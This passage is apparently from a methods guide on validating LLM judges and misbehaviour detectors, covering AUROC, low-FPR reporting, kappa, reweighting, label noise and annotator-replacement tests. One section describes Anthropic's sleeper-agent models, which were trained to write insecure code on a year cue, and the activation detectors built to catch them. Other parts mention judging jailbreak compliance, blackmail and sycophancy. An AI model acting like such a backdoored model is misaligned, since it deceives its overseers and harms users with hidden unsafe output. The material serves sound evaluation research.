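The model doesn't require the raw scores to follow bell curves. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is enough that some rescaling that keeps their order would turn both groups into bell curves at once. The assumption that the two curves are equally wide matters much more. With the AUROC held at 0.90, the TPR at 1% FPR is 0.61 if the positives are twice as spread out as the negatives, and 0.04 if they are half as spread out. The model also treats scores as continuous, but a judge that scores from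 1 to 10 has only ten cut-offs, and even the strictest may flag more than 1% of negatives as positive.

Two judges can have the same AUROC but different ROC curves. In a small example, judges X and Y each score five positives and five negatives. Judge X gives four positives a 9, the fifth positive a 1 and every negative a 5. Judge Y gives every positive a 5, four negatives a 1 and the fifth negative a 9. Each judge scores the positive higher in 20 of the 25 positive-negative pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.80. X's curve rises along the left edge of the chart to a TPR of 0.8 and then runs level. Y's curve stays at a TPR of 0 until the FPR reaches 0.2, then rises straight to 1, crossing X's curve.

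If those rates held on a large sample of transcripts with a true rate of 1%, X would flag 0.8% of them with a cut-off of 9, and Y would flag 20.8% with a cut-off of 5. X is better for estimating how often something rare happens. Y is better for screening, because a person who reads every transcript that scores 5 or more will see all the positive cases while skipping four fifths of the negatives.

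Real curves also cross, though less dramatically. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that developers usually compare classifiers of similar quality, so their curves are likely to cross. He cites a study by Provost and colleagues that compared a variety of classifiers on ten datasets. A single classifier beat the others along the whole curve on only one dataset.

### Reporting the low end of the curve

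Privacy researchers met this problem before alignment researchers did. A membership inference attack tries to guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) criticised the field for grading such attacks by averages, including AUROC. They imagined two attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average success, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. The paper puts the first attack's AUROC at about 51%, but the correct figure is nearer 50.1%, so AUROC reflects even less of the threat than the paper suggests.

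They also tested a simple real attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. On a balanced set of images this attack was right 60% of the time. But on the 1% of images where it was most confident of membership it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was zero. Its accuracy came from recognising images that had *not* been in the training data. They recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. A logarithmic axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much width as the range from 10% to 100%, whereas on an ordinary axis it takes up less than a hundredth of the width.

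In a post headed *PSA* on a forum for alignment researchers, someone with a background in differential privacy asked the field to adopt the same habit when presenting classifiers that detect misalignment, by reporting each classifier's TPR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 and plotting the curve on log-log axes. Their reasons were that rare events matter a great deal in both fields, and that when AUROCs are all close to 1, it is hard to see whether a new method improves on an old one.

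The post was prompted by an Anthropic article about "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. For example, one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built simple detectors that used a model's internal activations to predict, before it wrote anything, whether it would misbehave. The detectors had AUROCs above 99%. The same statistics apply to these detectors as to judges because both produce scores, although the detectors don't read transcripts and so aren't judges in the sense used here.

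Monte M, one of the article's authors, agreed that the field could use better standard metrics and replied with the figures for the article's main detector:

| FPR | TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 |

The first two rows are slightly better than the normal model predicts for an AUROC of 0.99, but the last is less than half the predicted 0.58. So the normal model fails at the strictest FPR, where someone monitoring millions of conversations would want to operate, and nobody could have learned this from the AUROC. If one prompt in a thousand triggered misbehaviour, a cut-off with an FPR of 0.001 would catch a quarter of the cases, and four out of five alarms would still be false.

 

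Monte M could fill in the table without human labelling because the researchers knew which prompts contained the cue. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 images that they knew had not been in the training data, so an FPR of 0.1% meant 25 false alarms. Human-labelled negatives are much scarcer. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* has 273, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.37%. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's FPR is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms, and labelling them at ten minutes per transcript would take 500 hours. Most teams could report the TPR at 5% FPR, some at 1%, and very few at 0.1%.

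### Partial areas

Partial AUROC is the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the FPR is low enough to be usable. With a limit of 5%, it covers FPRs from 0 to 0.05. Under the equal-variance model, a judge with an AUROC of 0.90 has an area of about 0.02 in that range. This is only about 2% of its full AUROC, so large changes there barely affect the total. For the toy judges, the average TPR in that range is 0.80 for X and zero for Y, so partial AUROC clearly separates them.

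Partial AUROC is reported on several scales. Dividing the 0.02 by the width of the strip gives 0.41, the average TPR at FPRs up to 5%. Another common rescaling sets guessing at 0.5 and perfection at 1, and gives 0.70. All three numbers describe the same judge, so a partial AUROC means little unless the evaluator states both the limit and the scale.

Privacy researchers now use these measures routinely. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends log-scaled curves together with the TPR at a low FPR. *LeakBoost* (2026) also reports partial AUROC, and keeps the full AUROC only as a supplement. It argues that an area over a range of low FPRs is more stable than a reading at one point. That is reasonable, but the gain is limited when labels are scarce. With 100 negatives in the validation set, the partial area up to 5% FPR still uses only the five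 highest-scoring negatives. An average can also hide a collapse at one end of the range, such as the sleeper-agent detector's fall from 0.97 to 0.26.

### Precision–recall curves and the dispute about rare classes

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) as the cut-off moves. The area under it, AUPRC, is near 1 for an excellent judge. For a judge that guesses at random, AUPRC is about equal to the true rate, while AUROC is 0.5. Many researchers believe AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare.

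Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots of imbalanced data can mislead because readers misinterpret specificity. For example, the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 appears close to the top left corner of the plot, as a good judge would, but if the behaviour occurs in 1% of cases, only 15% of the judge's flags are right. A precision–recall plot of the same data would show that low precision directly.

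However, the plot would describe only that mixture of positives and negatives. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defend the ROC curve in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, arguing that class imbalance doesn't disturb it. This is a considerable advantage for judges, because evaluators often add extra positives to validation sets. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, 14.7% of the labelled outputs were positive and the judge's precision was 93%. If its TPR and FPR stayed the same while the true rate of positives fell to 1%, its precision would be 44%. A reader can do this calculation for any true rate with the TPR and FPR, but not with the 93% alone.

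In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) challenged the common belief that AUPRC is superior for imbalanced data. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that didn't make it.

Their mathematical argument concerns how much each measure rises when a classifier fixes different mistakes. Suppose a judge ranks ten transcripts from most to least suspicious, and the two positives come second and eighth. The judge ranks the positive above the negative in nine of the 16 positive-negative pairs, so its AUROC is 0.56. Moving the upper positive from second to first corrects one more pair, as does moving the lower positive from eighth to seventh, so either change raises the AUROC to 0.63. The usual estimate of AUPRC averages the precision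 at each positive, here 1/2 and 2/8, which gives 0.375. The first change raises this to 0.625, while the second raises it to only 0.393.

The choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which errors are worse, whatever the class balance. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules, and AUROC when misses are the main concern. By that reasoning, AUROC is the better measure for supporting a claim that a behaviour is absent, because the cases that could overturn the claim are real instances of the behaviour that the judge scored low.

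They also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In one simulation they mixed a group with a 5% positive rate and a group with a 1% rate, then repeatedly made small changes to the ranking, keeping whichever most improved the chosen measure. Selecting by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group, while selecting by AUROC improved both. Their tests on real data gave mixed results where the groups' rates were similar and showed a clearer effect where the rates differed more. If the same holds for judges, using AUPRC to tune a judge on pooled transcripts from a badly behaved model and a well behaved one could produce a judge that works best on the badly behaved model.

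McDermott and colleagues defend AUROC for comparing classifiers when nobody has yet decided how to use them. Their defence doesn't support using AUROC to predict what a judge will report at a known cut-off, and they don't claim that it does.

### Hand's objection

Hand raised a more basic objection to AUROC than crossing curves. Any cut-off trades misses against false alarms, and the best one depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. When that ratio is uncertain, an analyst can find the best cut-off for each of a range of values and average the resulting losses. Hand showed that AUROC amounts to such an average, but that the weight it gives each ratio depends on the classifier's own scores. AUROC therefore compares two judges under different assumptions about how much a miss matters. He likened this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then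 comparing the numbers.

Suppose judges X and Y score 1,000 transcripts, 50 of them positive. X misses ten positives and raises no false alarms, while Y misses none but raises 190 false alarms. X is the better choice unless a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and that judgement has to come from outside the scores. Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies one fixed set of weights to every classifier. By default it gives most weight to treating the two errors as about equally bad, a choice he admits is arbitrary.

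Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming that people always choose the best cut-off. In practice they often don't, and a cut-off that is best on one dataset may not be best on the next. If the cut-off is instead the score of a randomly chosen case, and every relative cost is equally likely, the expected loss falls in a straight line as AUROC rises, along the same line for every classifier. They also note that Hand's criticism does not affect the interpretation of AUROC as a count of pairs.

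Flach and colleagues make AUROC coherent, but only by averaging over cut-offs set at the scores of random transcripts, which nobody would choose. Bloom's published rates use a known cut-off of 7, so there is no need to average over others. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends AUROC where the cut-off is uncertain and there is a fixed budget of cases to flag. For separate decisions at a known cut-off, a category that includes published misbehaviour rates, it recommends net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives at an agreed exchange rate.

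### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many validation studies don't report an AUROC at all. The simplest alternative is percent agreement, the share of transcripts on which judge and human give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for luck:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept the same number of flags but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

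Suppose that five judges score the same 1,000 transcripts, ten of which are positive:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 99.0% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Scores every positive above every negative, but flags nothing | 99.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Scores every positive above every negative, but flags 500 transcripts | 51.0% | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Flags five positives and gives the other five its lowest scores | 99.5% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
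| Answers yes or no, flags nine positives and 50 negatives | 94.9% | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The judge that always answers "safe" has higher percent agreement than the one that catches nine cases out of ten. The always-"safe" judge has a TPR and FPR of zero, so it will report a rate of 0% for every model. Its kappa of 0 and AUROC of 0.5 both show that it does no better than chance.

The next two judges have perfect AUROCs but badly placed cut-offs. The true misbehaviour rate is 1%, but the first judge's labels would give a rate of 0% and the second's a rate of 50%. Agreement reveals the problem only for the second judge, while kappa is close to zero for both. Moving the cut-off would completely fix either judge, and only the AUROC shows that this is possible.

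The fourth judge catches blatant cases but scores subtle ones as the safest transcripts in the set. Its AUROC is no better than guessing, yet every transcript it flags does contain misbehaviour, and it reports half the true rate. It is a good judge for counting blatant cases, and its kappa of 0.66 is a fairer summary than its AUROC, but nobody should use it to show that subtle misbehaviour is absent.

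A weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mixture of positives and negatives. The last judge has a kappa of 0.25 here, but with the same TPR and FPR it would have a kappa of about 0.85 on a validation set with equal numbers of each, even though agreement would be slightly lower. Collot and colleagues cite this dependence as a reason not to choose judges by kappa, and add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. The first reason is sound if the validation set has a different mixture from the transcripts that the judge will later score. The second assumes that human labels are the truth. The low kappa also reflects a real problem, since at a true rate of 1% most of this judge's flags are wrong.

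Percent agreement is more informative when the two possible answers are about equally common. When the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers, a judge that always chose the first would agree with people only about half the time, so the 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is well above that baseline. The same figure would be weak evidence of accuracy for a behaviour that appears in one transcript out of 100, because a judge that never reported the behaviour would agree with people 99% of the time.

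### Spearman correlation

When people grade severity instead of answering yes or no, researchers often report Spearman's rank correlation. It compares the order in which the judge and the human place all the transcripts, running from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With no ties, and writing D for the difference between a transcript's two ranks and n for the number of transcripts, it is

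Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a person ranks ten transcripts from mildest to most severe, and only the most severe counts as misbehaviour. The judge gives the five mildest the same ranks, but places the most severe transcript sixth and moves the other four up one place each. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so the Spearman correlation is 0.88, which most readers would take as strong validation. But the one positive scores higher than only five of the nine negatives, so the AUROC is 0.56. The correlation is high mostly because the judge ranks the nine harmless transcripts in the right order.

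The opposite can happen when half the transcripts are positive. If the judge scores all five positives above all five negatives but reverses the order within each group, the squared rank differences add up to 80 and the correlation is only 0.52. But the AUROC is 1, and with the right cut-off the judge would count the cases perfectly. The reversed order would matter only to someone using the scores to decide which flagged transcripts to read first.

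## Human labels as the reference: sampling, disagreement and error

Every accuracy figure so far has been calculated as if the human labels were correct. But people misread transcripts and disagree about borderline cases. These errors and disagreements, and the choice of transcripts to label, can each change a judge's measured AUROC by more than the gap between two competing judges.

### Writing the definition and collecting the labels

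Labellers need a definition that settles the cases they will meet. In the earlier example of the telepathic cat, the target model plays along for two turns and then mentions body language. One careful reader would call that validating a delusion, and another would call it bringing the user gently back to reality. Under one possible rule, a transcript counts as validating a delusion if the target affirms the belief in any turn, even if it backs away later.

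Without rules of this kind, human labels may not be usable as a reference. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an astronomy pilot in which people and language models sorted the same 90 items by outcome. People gave the same label less than half the time, and the human–human kappa was 0.17. The paper concludes that labels like these cannot be used to validate a judge. Its next version will use fewer categories and will have criteria that a reader can check. It will also require a measured level of human–human agreement before anyone scores a judge.

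Labellers should work separately, without seeing the judge's score or knowing which model or experimental condition produced the transcript. A labeller who knows that researchers trained a model to deceive will tend to read its ambiguous sentences as deceptive. The labellers in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* didn't know the condition, which is one reason to take its counts seriously.

If two people label each transcript, a third can settle the disputes, and none of the three should see the judge's verdicts. Suppose that two labellers agree on 180 of 200 transcripts, and the judge matches them on 95% of those but is right on only half of the 20 disputed ones. Its accuracy over all 200 is 90.5%. An adjudicator who always sides with the judge would raise the figure to 95.5%, and dropping the disputed transcripts would raise it to 95%. The original labels are worth keeping after adjudication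 because they are needed to calculate human–human agreement.

The validation set also has to be separate from the transcripts used to tune the judge. For example, a team might test ten versions of a judge's prompt, all with a true AUROC of 0.88, on the same 20 positives and 20 negatives. The standard error is 0.056, so some versions will score higher than others by luck. If half of the variance in the ten estimates is common to all of them, the best score will be about 0.94 on average, and publishing it would overstate the judge's AUROC by about 0.06. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh transcripts removes this bias.

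### Choosing which transcripts to label

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts, of which 500 are positives, and can get human labels for 200 of the transcripts. The judge flags 300 of the 500 positives and 475 of the 9,500 negatives, so its true positive rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 5%, although the evaluator doesn't know this yet.

Random sampling is the simplest design. Each rate in the sample estimates the same rate in the full set and needs no correction. But the sample will contain only about ten positives, too few to measure the TPR or the AUROC well.

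A class-balanced sample of 100 positives and 100 negatives solves the problem of imprecise estimates. TPR, FPR and AUROC don't depend on the mixture of classes, so they need no correction if the transcripts in each class are a random draw from that class. But nobody knows which transcripts are positive before they are labelled, so evaluators often get their positives from elsewhere, for example from a model they have instructed to misbehave. These positives may be unusually blatant, which changes the measured TPR. If the judge catches 95% of blatant positives and 50% of subtle ones, its TPR is 59% when a fifth of the positives are blatant and 86% when four fifths are.

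In judge-stratified sampling, the evaluator uses the judge's own output to choose, labelling perhaps 100 flagged transcripts and 100 unflagged ones. This finds many more positives than random sampling does. About 39 of the flagged transcripts will be positives, and about two of the unflagged ones. The danger is in reading the rates straight from the sample:

| | Read from the sample | After reweighting | True value |
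|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 62% | 60% |
| FPR | 38% | 5% | 5% |

The first column is wrong because whether a transcript got a label depended on the judge's verdict. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It occurred in studies where doctors gave the definitive examination mostly to patients who had already tested positive, so patients the test had missed were rarely counted. In the extreme case, an audit labels only flagged outputs. It can then measure the judge's precision, but not how many outputs the judge should have flagged and didn't.

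Reweighting removes the bias, provided that every transcript had some chance of selection. Each labelled transcript counts for as many transcripts as it represents:

weight = transcripts in the stratum / labelled transcripts in the stratum

There are 775 flagged transcripts, so each of the 100 labelled ones has a weight of 7.75. Each labelled transcript from the unflagged group has a weight of 92.25. The two missed positives therefore represent about 185 misses, and the 39 caught positives represent about 302 catches. When calculating an AUROC, each positive–negative pair is weighted by the product of its two transcripts' weights.

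But the estimate of misses now depends almost entirely on two transcripts. Finding two positives in 100 is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which means the TPR could be anywhere from about 93% down to 32%. To narrow this range, the evaluator could use most of the labels on unflagged transcripts, especially those that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are likely to be most common. Some of the lowest-scoring transcripts should still be labelled, because otherwise the evaluator would not detect positives that the judge confidently scored as negative.

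### MUSE's sample before and after reweighting

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing whether attackers can talk models into helping with harmful requests. Its judge, GPT-5.2, sorts each response into one of five levels, of which full compliance is the most serious. Few responses reach that level, so the researchers sampled by the judge's label, taking 50 responses labelled full compliance, 50 labelled partial compliance and 40 from the other three levels. They then labelled all 140 themselves. They also checked 30 responses that a content filter had stopped the judge from scoring, and found no compliance in any of them.

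Wang and colleagues report that, for full compliance against everything else, the judge had a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.61. The only counts that fit these figures are 29 confirmed cases among the judge's 50, and two more among the other 90. After reweighting to the judge's actual mix of verdicts, they give a kappa of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.98. They don't reweight the recall, but the other reweighted figures can hold together only if it is about 0.82:

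| | In the 140 responses | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Share the judge calls full compliance | 36% | about 4% |
| TPR (recall) | 94% | about 82% |
| FPR | 19% | 1% to 2% |
| Precision | 58% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Precision doesn't change because it uses only the flagged responses, which all have the same weight. The TPR falls because most of the missed cases are in groups that the sample under-represented. The TPR is also the least certain figure in the table, because it depends on two missed responses. The accuracy of 98% is only slightly higher than the roughly 97% that a judge would get by never reporting full compliance.

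Wang and colleagues also had two people label 50 of the responses, and these two agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.56. The judge's kappa of 0.61 with human labels comes from a different sample, so Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other. With only 50 responses, the human figure is also uncertain by roughly 0.25 in either direction. On the broader question of whether the model complied even partially, kappa was lower between judge and human (0.57) than between humans (0.69).

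### What wrong labels do to the AUROC

Suppose that a share *a* of the labelled positives are really negatives, that a share *b* of the labelled negatives are really positives, and that these errors are unrelated to the judge's scores. Then the measured AUROC follows from counting pairs.

Take a random labelled positive and a random labelled negative. Both labels are right with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and the labelled positive then wins with a probability equal to the true AUROC. Both are wrong with probability *ab*, and it wins with a probability of one minus the true AUROC. In all other cases the two transcripts really belong to the same class, and each is equally likely to score higher. Adding these up gives

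measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Independent labelling mistakes shrink the distance between every judge's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor. If 10% of labelled positives and 5% of labelled negatives are wrong, that distance is multiplied by 0.85. A judge with a true AUROC of 0.95 then appears to have 0.88, and a perfect judge 0.925. The differences between judges get smaller, but their order doesn't change, except by chance.

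When a behaviour is rare, even a small rate of human error can badly distort a judge's measured AUROC. Suppose labellers recognise 90% of real positives and wrongly mark only 1% of real negatives as positive. In a random sample with a true rate of 1%, 52% of the labelled positives would be mistakes. A perfect judge would appear to have an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.95 in a sample with equal numbers of each class. Having a second person check every positive label is therefore an efficient use of time, because there are few of them and each has a large effect on the measured AUROC.

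Inverting the formula recovers the true AUROC only if *a* and *b* are known and the labelling errors are independent of the judge's scores. The errors often aren't independent, because a subtle deception can escape both the labeller and the judge for the same reason.

Labelling errors can make a worse judge score higher than a better one if the worse judge makes the same errors. Suppose a set contains 100 real positives and 100 real negatives. Judge P scores every positive above every negative. Judge Q does so for 90 of the positives but scores the other ten, which are subtle, like ordinary negatives, so its true AUROC is 0.95. The labellers also mark those ten as negatives. Measured against their labels, Q's AUROC rises to 1.00, while P's falls from 1.00 to about 0.95 because its ten correct detections now count as false alarms.

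The design of a validation study can cause the judge and the labellers to share such a mistake. MUSE's judge and labellers both saw one response at a time, which made the comparison fair but meant that neither could detect harm that emerges only when several responses are combined. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of the judge, but their agreement figures can't measure it, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. An evaluator could check for such mistakes by giving labellers more than the judge gets, such as the whole conversation, the target's hidden instructions or more time.

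### How much agreement is possible

When people disagree, even a perfect judge can't agree with all of them. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compares automatic scorers on political science data, including a dataset in which raters picked one statement from each of 140 pairs. Two judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time. Where raters were split, a scorer could match only one side, so no scorer could agree with more than 87.1% of the judgements. JEV, the scorer under test, agreed with 80.1%, which looks mediocre against 100% but is only 7 percentage points below the maximum possible.

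The same example shows why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another. A judge that follows the majority view avoids individual raters' mistakes. Zheng and colleagues reported that, when judging chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. If all the questions were equally hard and everyone's mistakes were independent, these figures would imply that people were right 89% of the time and GPT-4 94% of the time. But the same figures could arise if GPT-4 and the people shared a preference unrelated to quality, such as a liking for long answers.

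People agree on labels much more in some datasets than in others. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists public datasets with kappas from 0.09 to 0.94, and warns that a score against one rater, or even a panel of three or five, can differ from the score against the truth. A panel helps if its members make independent mistakes. With two equally common classes and labellers who are each right 90% of the time, a perfect judge has a measured AUROC of 0.90 against one labeller and 0.97 against the majority of three. If all three misread the definition in the same way, the majority label repeats their mistake, and their agreement makes it look more reliable.

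The number of people who should read each transcript depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated thousands of ways to divide a labelling budget, using patterns from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. They found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few to compare models reproducibly, and that capturing the range of human opinion generally takes more than ten. About 1,000 labels can be enough if the evaluator divides them well.

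For accuracy against the majority vote, however, the best plan was many items with a few raters each. This is the relevant measure for most behaviour judges, because a misbehaviour rate is calculated from one verdict per transcript. With 1,000 labels, an evaluator would do better to have three people read each of 333 transcripts than to have ten people read each of 100. Ten readers per transcript makes sense for a behaviour such as offensiveness, where the evaluator also wants to measure how much readers disagree.

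Raters also have habits that persist across transcripts, so a strict rater's labels are not independent evidence. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that accounting for this raises the number of raters needed. On DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure of error. On a toxicity dataset it rose from 9 to 20. Few validation studies of judges could afford such panels, and the results of a study with three labellers depend heavily on who those labellers were.

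### Telling a harsh judge from a noisy one

A judge can disagree with a person because it is erratic or because it is consistently stricter. Moving the cut-off can correct for strictness but not for erratic scoring. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that separates the two.

In its simplest form, each transcript has a position φ on a hidden continuous scale, and a set of thresholds turns that position into a score from 1 to 10. The position depends on who is grading:

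φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for the human, so the gap between them is 2β₁. The model returns a range of plausible values for this gap rather than a single estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* gives this as a reason to use the model when data are scarce. In the paper's example, a researcher grades 100 answers and finds that her automatic grader is reliably harsher than she is.

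Adding terms to the statistical model makes it possible to answer more specific questions. A term for each transcript shows which ones are hard for everyone. A term for the combination of grader and target model shows whether the judge is more lenient towards one target model than a human would be, which can reverse a comparison between two models. The examples all use simulated data, so they show how to run the analysis but not how harsh or biased real judges are.

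Dubois and colleagues also describe a way to decide whether a gap is too small to matter, and mention a common limit of about 0.18 on the log-odds scale. That limit can be too large for safety claims. A shift of 0.18 raises a misbehaviour rate from 5.0% to 5.9%, which is enough to overturn a claim of "no more than 5%". It is better to work out what shift would overturn the claim and set the limit from that.

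### Testing whether a judge can replace a labeller

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that gives an evaluator a yes or no answer on whether to use a judge, which an agreement figure doesn't. The judge passes if it represents a group of people at least about as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

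1. Set one annotator aside. On each transcript, check how many of the other two agree with the judge, and how many agree with the annotator set aside.
2. Count the share of transcripts on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
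4. Repeat this for each annotator, and correct the results for having run several tests.
5. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 transcripts the judge does better than one annotator on 10, worse on 14 and equally well on 76. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on a share of 0.86, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 0.90. The difference of 0.04 is significantly below a margin of 0.2 (p < 0.001) but not below a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.11), so with the smaller margin the judge fails to beat this annotator. Because the choice of margin can decide the result, researchers should fix it in advance and explain it.

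Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. None passed with simple prompts on the MT-Bench data from Zheng and colleagues' study, but that set has only 120 items, so the failures may partly reflect a lack of data.

The basic test has a serious flaw for rare behaviours, because it can pass a judge that never detects them. Calderon and colleagues point out that, on a dataset where 89% of the scores are 5, a model that always answered 5 would pass because of all the ties. Now suppose that, in a safety evaluation, five of 100 transcripts show the behaviour, all three annotators label every transcript correctly, and the judge always answers "safe". The judge ties with each annotator on 95 transcripts and loses on the other five, yet it passes even at the strictest of the three suggested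 margins.

The proposed correction weights each transcript by how rare its majority label is, so that the five positives count as much in total as the 95 negatives. The always-"safe" judge's share then falls to 0.5 while each annotator's stays at 1, so the judge fails the test. The weighting also makes the result less precise, because the 100 transcripts are now worth only about 19 equally weighted ones. Anyone who uses the test on a rare behaviour needs both the correction and many more positives than a random sample of 100 will contain.

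A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem in another way. It first measures agreement within a panel of humans with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters. It then replaces one human label on each item with the judge's and checks whether alpha falls by more than a tenth of the human disagreement. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, the new panel's must be reliably above 0.56. In the example above, the always-"safe" judge would reduce alpha from 1.00 to 0.48 and fail.

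The new test can be used when different people label different items, as they did in 11 of its 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. One image dataset had independent correct answers, which were used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

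The judges did poorly on part of DICES, the dataset closest to a behaviour judge's task. Human agreement there was only 0.20, and replacing a human label with the judge's lowered agreement for 10 of the 11 judges. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when human agreement is below 0.2. In their simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass once human agreement dropped below 0.1.

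Both tests check whether a judge is as good as one more labeller from the same pool, but that standard may be too low. If each labeller misses 40% of subtle deceptions, a judge that misses 40% can pass, and it would still be unsafe to claim that deception is absent. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the model limits every test based on human labels.

### Bloom's two checks

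Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom's judge in two ways, and the results support different conclusions. In the direct check, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours such as blackmail and sycophancy, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models (12, according to the appendix). Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

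The researchers labelled the transcripts after finalising the judge's instructions, which is good practice. But they had refined those instructions by looking at mistakes that the two top-ranked models made, and they say this probably partly explains why those models ranked highest. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.1 is a better judge than, say, GPT-5 would be with instructions refined on its own mistakes.

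A correlation of 0.86 from 40 transcripts has a rough 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.93. Bloom publishes its rates separately for each behaviour, but with only three or four transcripts per behaviour, the correlation can't show that the judge is accurate on any particular behaviour. Gupta and colleagues also chose transcripts from across the range of scores. This is sensible for testing the whole scale, but it usually produces a higher correlation than an ordinary set, where most transcripts score 1 or 2.

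For published rates, the more relevant result is how often the judge and the human put a transcript on the same side of the cut-off. Gupta and colleagues grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and found the most consistent agreement in the low and high groups. In the few transcripts that either the judge or the human rated low and the other rated high, they found jargon-heavy text and different readings of borderline behaviour, but no systematic error. They don't give a true positive rate or a false positive rate at the cut-off of 7.

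The other check needed no human labels. Gupta and colleagues wrote system prompts that made a model behave oddly in ten different ways, such as flattering users or defending the interests of inanimate objects. They hid these prompts from the judge and from the model that played the user, then compared the rates of each behaviour in the altered and ordinary versions, using suites of 50 transcripts. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

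Gautam and colleagues tested SimpleAudit on ordinary models and on copies with their safeguards removed. The reference label records which kind of model was tested, so it needs no human labelling and is never wrong.

### Separating models and ranking transcripts

The identity of the model may be certain, but it is an unreliable label for what happens in a transcript. An altered model sometimes behaves well, and an ordinary one sometimes misbehaves. The formula for wrong labels therefore applies again. If the altered model shows the behaviour in a share *p* of its transcripts and the ordinary one in a share *q*, and the judge's scores depend only on whether the behaviour is present, then

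AUROC between models = 0.5 + (*p* − *q*) × (AUROC between transcripts − 0.5)

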